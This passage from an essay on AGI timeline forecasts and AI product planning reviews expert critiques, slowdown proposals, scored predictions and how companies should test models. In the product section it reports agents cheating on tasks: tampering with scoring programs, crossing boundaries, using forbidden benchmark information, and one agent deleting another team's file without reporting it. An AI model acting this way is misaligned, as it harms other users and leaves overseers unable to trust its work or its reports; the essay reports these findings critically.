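A more basic objection is that language models are the wrong kind of system and can't become AGI, however much compute they get. Its best-known advocates are Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the world. He once calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as a leading language model of the time was trained on. He thinks a system without that sensory experience can't predict the consequences of its actions well enough to plan. He wants AI to learn by predicting abstract features of video and other sensory data, rather than individual pixels.

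LeCun also argues that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each fragment of text has a probability e of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n fragments stays right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

Small errors add up over a long answer, as they do over an agent's steps on a long job. If each fragment of an answer had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 10,000 fragments would almost never be free of errors.

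Reasoning models have largely refuted this second argument. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Neon produced an average of almost 10,000 fragments of reasoning per question and was right 96.8% of the time. By LeCun's formula, that accuracy would require a fatal error in only about one fragment in 300,000. More plausibly, most errors aren't fatal because the model notices and corrects them. LeCun's argument about experience has held up better, since the models were weakest at vision and extra reasoning helped least there. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on vision, which makes it hard to believe that the weakness is permanent.

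Marcus argues that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. More data fills some of the gaps, but new situations that nobody has recorded keep arising. He wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which store facts and rules explicitly.

Kelly and colleagues did find the kind of failures Marcus describes. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the famous version of a puzzle and ignored the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Some smaller models worked out the right answer step by step and then wrote down a different one. But that 8% is less than 1% of all answers, even though the questions were chosen to trip models up.

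The mathematical results of 2026 are stronger evidence against Marcus, because a model can't have memorized the solution to an open Millennium Prize problem. He could fairly reply that AI mathematics relies heavily on Lean, a system that checks proofs by explicit rules, so the success is partly due to the combination of neural networks and symbolic rules that he recommends. If so, developers have already adopted his approach without waiting for a new paradigm, and the need for it is little reason to expect a delay.

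Even if LeCun and Marcus are right that today's models can't become AGI, those models may help discover a method that can. Patel mentions the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, two years before its publication in 2017. Many researchers already knew its central idea, called attention. If the next breakthrough is also a combination of known ideas, an AI that is persistent and has read very widely is well placed to find it.

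Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects models to become superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026). This would make experiments far easier, but he doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature". He suspects that researchers who expect AI to surpass them soon are extrapolating from engineering. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise argues that fully automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence across all domains. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. A research system could therefore raise every benchmark score without producing an AI that gives better legal advice.

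Patel replies that good learning methods have tended to be general. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and these models are now useful in many other fields. Patel's history is right, but a useful model can still be far from expert. Since 2024 the clearest acceleration has been in mathematics and programming, as one would expect if Lambert and Reed were right. A sudden improvement in a field without checkable answers, such as management or teaching, would be good evidence for Patel.

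### Deliberate slowing

The arguments above all assume that developers go as fast as they can. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for them to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the pace of development. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

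A waiting period is the proposal with the clearest effect on timelines. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days voluntarily, as an experiment, and has delayed one pretraining run by six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the delays with the AI Futures Project's model.

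| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining has little effect by comparison. In Lifland's model, it delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

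*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait again. It is much shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. These estimates agree with Lifland's partly because they share a model, so any error in it would affect both. Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company that could decide what counts as "significantly greater" would lose less time.

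Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. In their results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by roughly two days, so a one-year delay would require waiting about six months. It would probably require longer, because the delay per day of waiting is smaller for the 60-day wait than for the 14-day one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scathingly compares the voluntary version to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

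Delays of this length matter for forecasts of 2027 but barely affect forecasts of 2035. In the lognormal example with a median wait of five years from April 2025, a five-month delay lowers the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from 23% to 17%, but lowers the chance by the end of 2035 only from 83% to 82%.

A much longer delay would require something like the plan Lifland prefers, in which the United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible and then tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than America's lead over China allows. A slowdown that long would change forecasts for 2035.

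## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2027 or 2035, but many of the same forecasters also made predictions about 2025 and 2026. Most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The main exceptions are the heads of AI companies, who promised some things too early, and *AI 2027*, which predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred.

### *AI 2027* against the calendar

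In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast real progress was compared with the scenario. For example, if a company took eight months to reach a figure that took six months in the scenario, the pace was 75%. Overall, they estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

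The average is 58–66% if the scores are combined by category, while counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the lower figures were the better guide. By July their preliminary estimate had risen to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%. Some of that rise may come from a change of method, because the group had stopped counting its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been far from the actual result.

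| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Chinese models' lag behind the leader, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects and puts compute first | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |

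Revenue has since moved even further above the scenario's forecast. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario gave the leading company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The group's biggest error was expecting the public to become much more worried about AI than its chosen opinion survey shows, though it now wonders whether that was the wrong survey to use.

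Progress on time horizons by February was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

Critics of the February grading argued that the average obscured the most important prediction. The story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and that prediction scored only 17%. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. An invented example shows why this lowers the score so much. Suppose the story starts with AI making research 10% faster and reaches 20% ten months later, while the real speed-up goes from 5% to 11%. The real figure has more than doubled, but it scores very low because it has covered only a tenth of the distance from 10% to 20%. The explanation is reasonable, but it means they had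 misjudged the present, which should be easier to assess than the future.

In November this measure went from far behind the story to ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic is correct, the acceleration is five months ahead of the story. METR's lower figure for all developers could shrink or erase that lead. Because the measure can change this much in nine months, it is a poor basis for forecasting a date, even if it is the most relevant one.

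Stretching the rest of the story to match this pace gives a forecast. In the story, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, that would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. In August the AI Futures Project calculated that a 75% pace would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and a 60% pace in early 2028.

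A score of 75% means that events have moved more slowly than in the story, as its writers had expected, but faster than Lifland's median forecast implied. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for a superhuman coder was then 2030, at least 57 months after publication. The story reaches that point in March 2027, after 23 months, so his median implied a pace of at most 40% of the story's.

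So far, though, the grades cover the least controversial part of the scenario. Up to the end of 2026, it describes better agents, rising revenue and bigger data centres, which many people who reject its ending also expected. Its distinctive predictions begin in 2027. The writers also graded it themselves, and the 70–90% that Todd quotes is their figure, not an independent assessment.

### Benchmarks and revenue

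The largest set of scored forecasts for 2025 comes from a survey of 421 people, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Epoch AI scored the answers a year later with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

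| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
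| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasts were good on the whole. Some respondents had help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The largest error was on revenue, which respondents underestimated. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to triple at most, which would have given $19.2 billion even from the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion, but it grew 4.8 times.

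Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421. A few months later, Cotra was writing about having underestimated AI again.

Broader groups did worse. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

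Oddly, AI Digest's respondents predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly, while a panel of experts, answering at least half a year later, expected less progress over a longer period. The most likely reason is that people who follow AI closely had already accepted that progress sped up in 2024. Todd admits he doubted whether the faster trend would last, and made forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

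Todd's other mistake was to measure progress in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). On FrontierMath, the odds rose 34-fold between the 2% of November 2024 and the 40.7% of December 2025. Nine more months at that rate would give 89% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But starting the trend from o3's 24% in December 2024 gives only 55%. Even a forecaster who used odds could therefore have been nearly right or badly wrong, depending on whether the trend started before or after o3.

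Forecasts of the 80% time horizon quickly fell behind. The figure that LEAP's experts expected for the end of 2026 was nearly out of date before their survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The horizon was 3.1 hours in March 2026, so it would reach eight hours in September 2026 if it doubles every four months, or around the end of the year if it doubles every seven. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did, but on this question they predicted faster progress.

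Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. According to Todd, they had $100 billion by July. OpenAI's later figure of about $50 billion and Anthropic's $65 billion add up to about $115 billion, well above the forecast. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies, however, looks too high.

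### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters' worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved one 21 months later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes OpenAI's result that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop infinite values.

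Other groups' forecasts were closer, but still far too late. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In mid-2026 the median on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which adds time. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

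One early success doesn't prove that a median forecast was unreasonable. A forecaster whose median is 30 years away, with the same chance every year, gives the event about a 4% chance of happening within 21 months. What followed is much harder to explain as luck.

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the whole batch. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with complete computer-checked proofs. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements. OpenAI had by then withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which cost very roughly $100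 to $1,000, so these were not one-off efforts with enormous resources behind them.

Professional mathematicians were as surprised as the forecasters. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says one result, known as Quasi-Riemann, had seemed "complete science fiction". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, solved the full Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

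Todd says the mistake came from expecting a gap between solving hard problems whose answers somebody already knows and having new ideas. The gap turned out to be small. Many forecasters now expect a similar gap between writing code and choosing good experiments, or between passing tests and running a business. They may be right, since a computer can't check a business decision the way it can check a proof. But the mathematicians' experience is a good reason to be less sure that the gap will take decades to close.

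An error of 28 years on one milestone is a reason to put less weight on the survey dates for AGI. The researchers who answered in December 2024 belong to the same profession as those who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and they answered the same kind of question. The error means that the profession's long-range dates contain very little information, though the AGI dates may not be wrong by as much, or even in the same direction.

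### What company leaders promised

The heads of AI companies have mostly predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known public predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. Of those five, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's was correct. In a bet with Paul Christiano, he predicted that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

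One out of five is a poor record, but the sample is tiny and far from random. The site picks the most prominent predictions, and the ones that come due first tend to be the boldest. It also grades each prediction as either right or wrong, so one that comes true three months late counts the same as one that never does.

Todd proposes a gentler rule, that what company leaders say will happen in six months takes six to 18, or one to three times as long. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, so by this rule it could take until September 2026. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. For them, the prediction was months late and may still not be quite true. But Amodei didn't limit it to those companies, and it was much further off for software in general.

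Altman's claim is harder to grade. It was about 2025, so the rule allows until the end of 2027. Programmers began leaving agents to work alone on substantial projects in December 2025, and by August 2026 Anthropic said Claude was leading more than a quarter of its research and development work. In software, then, agents have joined the workforce roughly on the rule's schedule. An agent has also done purchasing for a café, but it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, so it has joined the workforce only in a loose sense.

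Musk made his claim in spring 2024, so tripling the wait extends his deadline to about spring 2029. A window that ends at three times the promised wait is easy to hit when the promise is for six months, but nearly useless when the promise is for several years. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 would extend to early 2031. Demis Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, counted from October 2026, would become a window from late 2028 to late 2035. Todd's rule is a sensible way to read a product announcement, but nobody has tested it on promises that long, and it can't show whether 2027 or 2035 is the better forecast.

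### From short forecasts to AGI dates

The record is lopsided because, until AGI arrives, a forecast can fail only once its date has passed. By December 2026, that has happened to forecasts of AGI by 2025 but not to forecasts of AGI in 2047. Until AGI arrives, all the visible failures will therefore come from people who gave early dates, whoever is right. Musk's missed forecast is evidence against his judgement, but it is little evidence about whether 2027 is too early.

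The number of underestimates also makes the forecasts look worse than they were. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and revenue all rose faster than expected over the same 18 months, probably mostly because of the faster trend since 2024. Anyone who misjudged that trend would have underestimated all four, so the misses are closer to one mistake than to four. If the trend slows, the same people could easily start overestimating.

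Forecasts of economic effects have been more accurate than forecasts of capability. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, a small error compared with those in mathematics. But it is easy to predict that national growth and employment will stay roughly normal, because in most years they do. Forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, the economic figure that changed most.

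The oldest case in the ledger is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The claim is graded on jobs in the ledger, and it clearly failed on that measure, since the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. How well the software reads scans is a separate question that these figures don't address. In mathematics, too, AI's abilities may have little practical effect for a while. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects that people who understood the ideas would find some.

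Even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would not settle the main disagreement about AGI. Epoch AI points out that two people, such as Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, can expect the same scores but give very different dates because they disagree about what the scores mean. Its survey results are consistent with this, since people with early and late dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were about equally accurate about 2025. The first prominent forecast that could help show which group is right is Anthropic's, which can be checked in early 2027.

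## Planning a product when the date is uncertain

Companies that build products on AI models have to decide, before anyone knows which forecasts are right, whether to design for what models can do today, what the next model will probably do, or AGI. For most products, the best plan is to build on current abilities and retest the models every few months. AGI dates matter more for commitments that last years.

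Suppose a company sells software to cafés and wants to add an agent that reorders stock. It could build one that drafts orders for the café owner to approve, and release it soon. Or it could design one that handles all the purchasing alone, and hope that models become good enough before the company runs out of money.

### The case for present abilities

The argument for building the simpler product has four premises:

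1. AGI forecasts differ by decades, and forecasters move their dates by years within months.
2. Even a correct AGI date would not show which tasks AI will be able to do, how reliably or at what price.
3. Customers pay for what works now.
4. A company can find out what works now by testing models on its own tasks.

If these are all true, the company will learn more about its ordering agent from a week of testing than from any AGI forecast.

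Forecasts can change faster than many companies can build a feature. Lifland's dates moved by more than two years in under three months. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of various signals about AI progress, and they put specific AGI dates in the lowest category. They give their highest rating to growth in compute, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates. A company therefore has good reason to avoid planning around a particular year and to expect models to keep improving.

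An AGI date also leaves out most of what a product team needs to know. The expert panel LEAP would count a system as AGI even if it cost five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Few café owners would pay that much for help with ordering milk. AI could also become good at ordering milk years before AGI arrives.

Even a very capable model may do a job in an unacceptable way. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without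 reporting the deletion.

The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
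| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These cheating rates don't closely follow general ability. Gemini 4 Neon did better than Claude Fable 5.2 on *Humanity's First Exam*, the Google team's test of questions that are easy for people, but it cheated about twice as often. The developer doesn't reliably predict the rate either, since Google's models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

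At these rates, an agent that handled 100 jobs a day would cheat on about one of them if it ran on GPT-6.2 Astra, and on 63 if it ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Real rates would probably be lower, because many ordinary jobs offer no tempting shortcut. However, an average over 25 scenarios can hide a high rate in one of them. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, but a company whose work resembled that scenario would have a serious problem.

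Customers mostly pay for what works now. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the financial software company Ramp, says in Anthropic's *Office Hours* that he tries to design for future models, but that the product has to work today because "otherwise we won't have a business". Better models also don't automatically make better products. 80,000 Hours quotes Patel's observation that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted.

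A product that almost works may not be worth much. According to Transcripts Wiki's *Cat Wu on AI Product*, Wu, the head of product for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, thinks teams get real leverage from an automation only when they have dealt with the last 5% of failures. Until then, someone has to check every result to find the one in twenty that went wrong.

A company can test the abilities of current models directly, which nobody can do with AGI. But the results apply only to the models it tested, and those may be out of date before the product launches.

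### The case for the next model

"We build for the model six months from now", says Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*. He advises founders to do the same and look for things that models do badly today, because models will get good at them. Sengottuvelu plans three to six months ahead, since a product designed for today's models may already be too late when it ships. METR's estimates of the doubling time for task length range from about three to seven months, which also suggests that models can improve a great deal within one development cycle.

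Claude Code is the best-known success of this approach. When it launched in early 2025, it wrote perhaps 10% of Cherny's code, according to the newsletter Product Tapas. In June 2026 Cherny said he had not written a line of code by hand for about eight months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*), which means he stopped about eight months after the launch. But Anthropic trains the models that Claude Code uses, so Cherny presumably knew much more about upcoming models than an outside founder would.

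People who build for the next model also want to avoid wasted work. Developers surround a model with software, often called a harness, that gives it tools, manages its context and limits what it can do. Some of this software compensates for the model's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that stopped work too early when its context window was nearly full. Engineers added software to clear the window, but Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the software became "dead weight".

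Anthropic also tested how well models continue a long job from summaries of their earlier work. On BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however large its budget for summaries. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The gain from Sonnet to Opus may be partly due to model size, but the 16-point gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 took only about three months.

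Hex, which makes software for data analysis, lost much more time. In 2023 it spent a year on an agent that would answer questions about data by writing code and drawing charts. The model often kept adding new steps endlessly, so the engineers made it choose a fixed template before it wrote any code. Hex's *Bitter lessons building AI products* describes the result as an excellent demo that failed on anything mildly complex. The long failure made the team slow to try again when a much better model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appeared in 2024. Later models made the agent work, and it became popular with customers.

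Both sides can use this story. Hex had the right idea and its workarounds became worthless, as Cherny would expect. But it lost a year building something the 2023 models couldn't support. It now advises teams to check first that current models can do what a feature requires. If a team has to invent a workaround for a model's lack of intelligence, Hex recommends dropping the project and trying again in about three months, or when a new model comes out.

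The software around a model, called the harness, can still be very valuable. *Agentic Engineering* reports that LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, raised its score on the benchmark Terminal Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the harness around GPT-5.2-Codex. Osmani argues in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a decent model with a great harness beats a great model with a bad one.

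How long the benefit lasts depends on what the software does. A spending limit or a connection to the café's sales records stays useful however capable the model becomes. Software that keeps the model on task may soon be obsolete, as happened with a to-do list that Claude Code once relied on. Even a short-lived workaround is worth building if it takes a week and earns money for six months.

Much of the advice to build for the next model comes from people who sell models and benefit if customers expect a lot from the next one. They are also talking about months, not years. In The PM Archive's (2026) summary, Wu argues for building products that don't fully work yet because an ability that is 40% reliable today could be 95% reliable with the next model. Those figures are illustrative, not measured. Podcast Digest's *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else* reports that Wu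 also thinks it is easy to design a product for an extremely strong AGI and hard to get the most out of the current model. None of this advice requires a date for AGI. The practical disagreement is about whether to build for today's models or those of about six months from now, and a company can decide that separately for each task.

### A worked choice

The café software company can compare its two products by their expected profit. The figures here are invented. The order-drafting agent costs 1 unit to build and has an 80% chance of earning 3:

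0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4

The fully independent agent costs 3 units. It earns 10, but only if models become good enough within the company's runway, which is the time until its money runs out. If p is the chance of that, the expected profit is

10p − 3

This is greater than 1.4 only if p is above 44%.

The calculation favors the ambitious product because it assumes that customers will certainly buy it if the technology works. If it had the same 80% chance of commercial success as the simpler product, p would have to be above 55%. But the new ability could also ruin the market for the simpler product. Even if that product then earned nothing, the threshold would only fall from 44% to about 35%.

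An AGI forecast is a poor way to estimate p. Suppose the ambitious product needed AGI, and the founders believed the lognormal forecast from the earlier example, with a median wait of five years from April 2025. If AGI had not arrived by December 2026, they would give it about a 22% chance of arriving within an 18-month runway. The bet requires twice that chance, so they would need enough money for more than three years. An ordering agent needs much less than AGI, so its chances are better, but the founders can judge how much better only by seeing how close present models come to doing the job. If a developer has promised the ability within six months, the wait could be as much as 18 months by Todd's rule of thumb, which is the whole runway.

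The company also has the option to wait. It could release the simpler product, spend another 0.2 units on a prototype of the ambitious one and on regular tests, and build the full version only if the ability arrives. Suppose that arriving late on the market cuts its earnings from 10 to 7. The expected profit is then

1.4 − 0.2 + p × (7 − 3) = 1.2 + 4p

| Chance that the ability arrives in time | Simpler product only | Commit to the ambitious product now | Simpler product, then wait |
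|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | −2.0 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Waiting is the best choice if p is between 5% and 70%, because the company spends the 3 units only when it knows the ability exists. The advantage of waiting shrinks if being first matters more. If a late product would earn only 4, committing now is the best choice if p is above about 47%.

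The start-up StackBlitz did something similar, though it had no profitable product to support it. It had spent seven years on technology for running programming environments in a web browser. In February 2024 its chief executive, Eric Simons, prototyped an AI app builder but thought the models weren't good enough. He got access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and had returned to the prototype by 1 July. The company launched it as Bolt.new in October. Annualized revenue, which had stalled at $0.7 million, reached $4 million in four weeks and $40 million in five months, according to Poyar's *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months*.

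StackBlitz had been weeks from shutting down, and its board had given Simons until the end of 2024 to show real progress, according to the conference site AI Engineer. Lenny's Newsletter describes a company that was almost out of money and mostly trying to survive so that it could keep trying things. If the model had come six months later, StackBlitz would probably have closed and few people would have heard of the prototype. People rarely write about start-ups that run out of money, so successes like this one are poor evidence of how often waiting works.

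### Testing the product's own tasks

Waiting works only if the company notices when models gain the ability. It can do this by testing new models regularly. The same tests show whether today's product is good enough to sell.

It should start by collecting tasks from its own work and keeping them private. The café software company could take 100 past orders, including awkward ones from a public holiday or the week the fridge broke, and record what a good manager would have bought. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute. The American standards agency NIST found agents solving benchmark tasks with information they weren't supposed to have. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Developers can also tune a model for a leaderboard. Sarma and colleagues cite Meta, which submitted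 a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed substantially from the one it released.

Someone should read the steps the agent took as well as its final order. Sengottuvelu's team relies more on individual runs than on overall benchmark scores. The team works out what the agent should have done at each point and whether the agent lacked a tool or information. Reading the steps can also reveal that an agent got the right result by cheating.

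The next step is to run every task several times, since a model that gets an order right once may get it wrong the next time. The size of the test limits what the company can conclude. If an agent succeeds on 90 out of 100 separate tasks, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so a rival that succeeds on 93 isn't clearly better. If it makes no dangerous mistakes in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The company would need about 3,000 such runs to be confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

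The company should then compare models by cost per completed task, because the price of an attempt can be misleading. If a is the price of an attempt, c the cost of checking it, s the success rate and h the cost of having a person redo a failed task, then

cost per completed task = a + c + (1 − s) × h

Suppose checking an order costs $1 and redoing one costs $10. A model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time then costs $2.50 per completed order, while one that costs $0.10 and succeeds 70% of the time costs $4.10. The $0.10 model is the better choice only if redoing an order costs less than $2. This calculation leaves out mistakes that the check misses, such as an order for 3,000 unwanted rubber gloves, which may matter more than everything it includes.

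Wu recommends first finding out what the best models can do, then reducing the cost as cheaper models catch up, according to a summary on MEXC. Ramp uses cheaper models for automations that no person is directing.

To benefit from new models, the company has to be able to replace the old one easily. The rest of the product shouldn't depend on how one model behaves, and the company should repeat all its tests before it switches. It may also need to remove old instructions. The programmer Simon Willison reports that adding examples to a model's standing instructions is no longer best practice for models such as Claude Fable 5. It is usually better to switch models between jobs than during one, because a different model can't use the text that the provider has stored after the old model processed it. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for reusing stored text.

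Limits on what the agent can do should stay in place no matter which model it uses. Ramp gives its agents read-only access to some systems. Anthropic suggests requiring a user's confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse. That requirement might have saved the other team's file in Gray Swan's test.

Tasks that nearly work belong on a list, with their scores and the reasons they failed, so that the company can retry them on each new model. Sengottuvelu's team tracks where models fail so that people can retry those problems after the next release. The Claude Code team tried automatic code review several times before a model made it reliable enough, according to Transcripts Wiki.

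When a task starts to pass, the company can run the agent in shadow, where it does the work alongside the existing system but nobody acts on its output. Ramp did this for several weeks with testing software that Claude Fable had written and Sengottuvelu had deliberately not read. After that, real users are the best test. Hex now lets customers use unfinished features because its own demos had made weak products look convincing. Willison reports that the Claude Code team releases features to Anthropic's employees first and ships only those they keep using.

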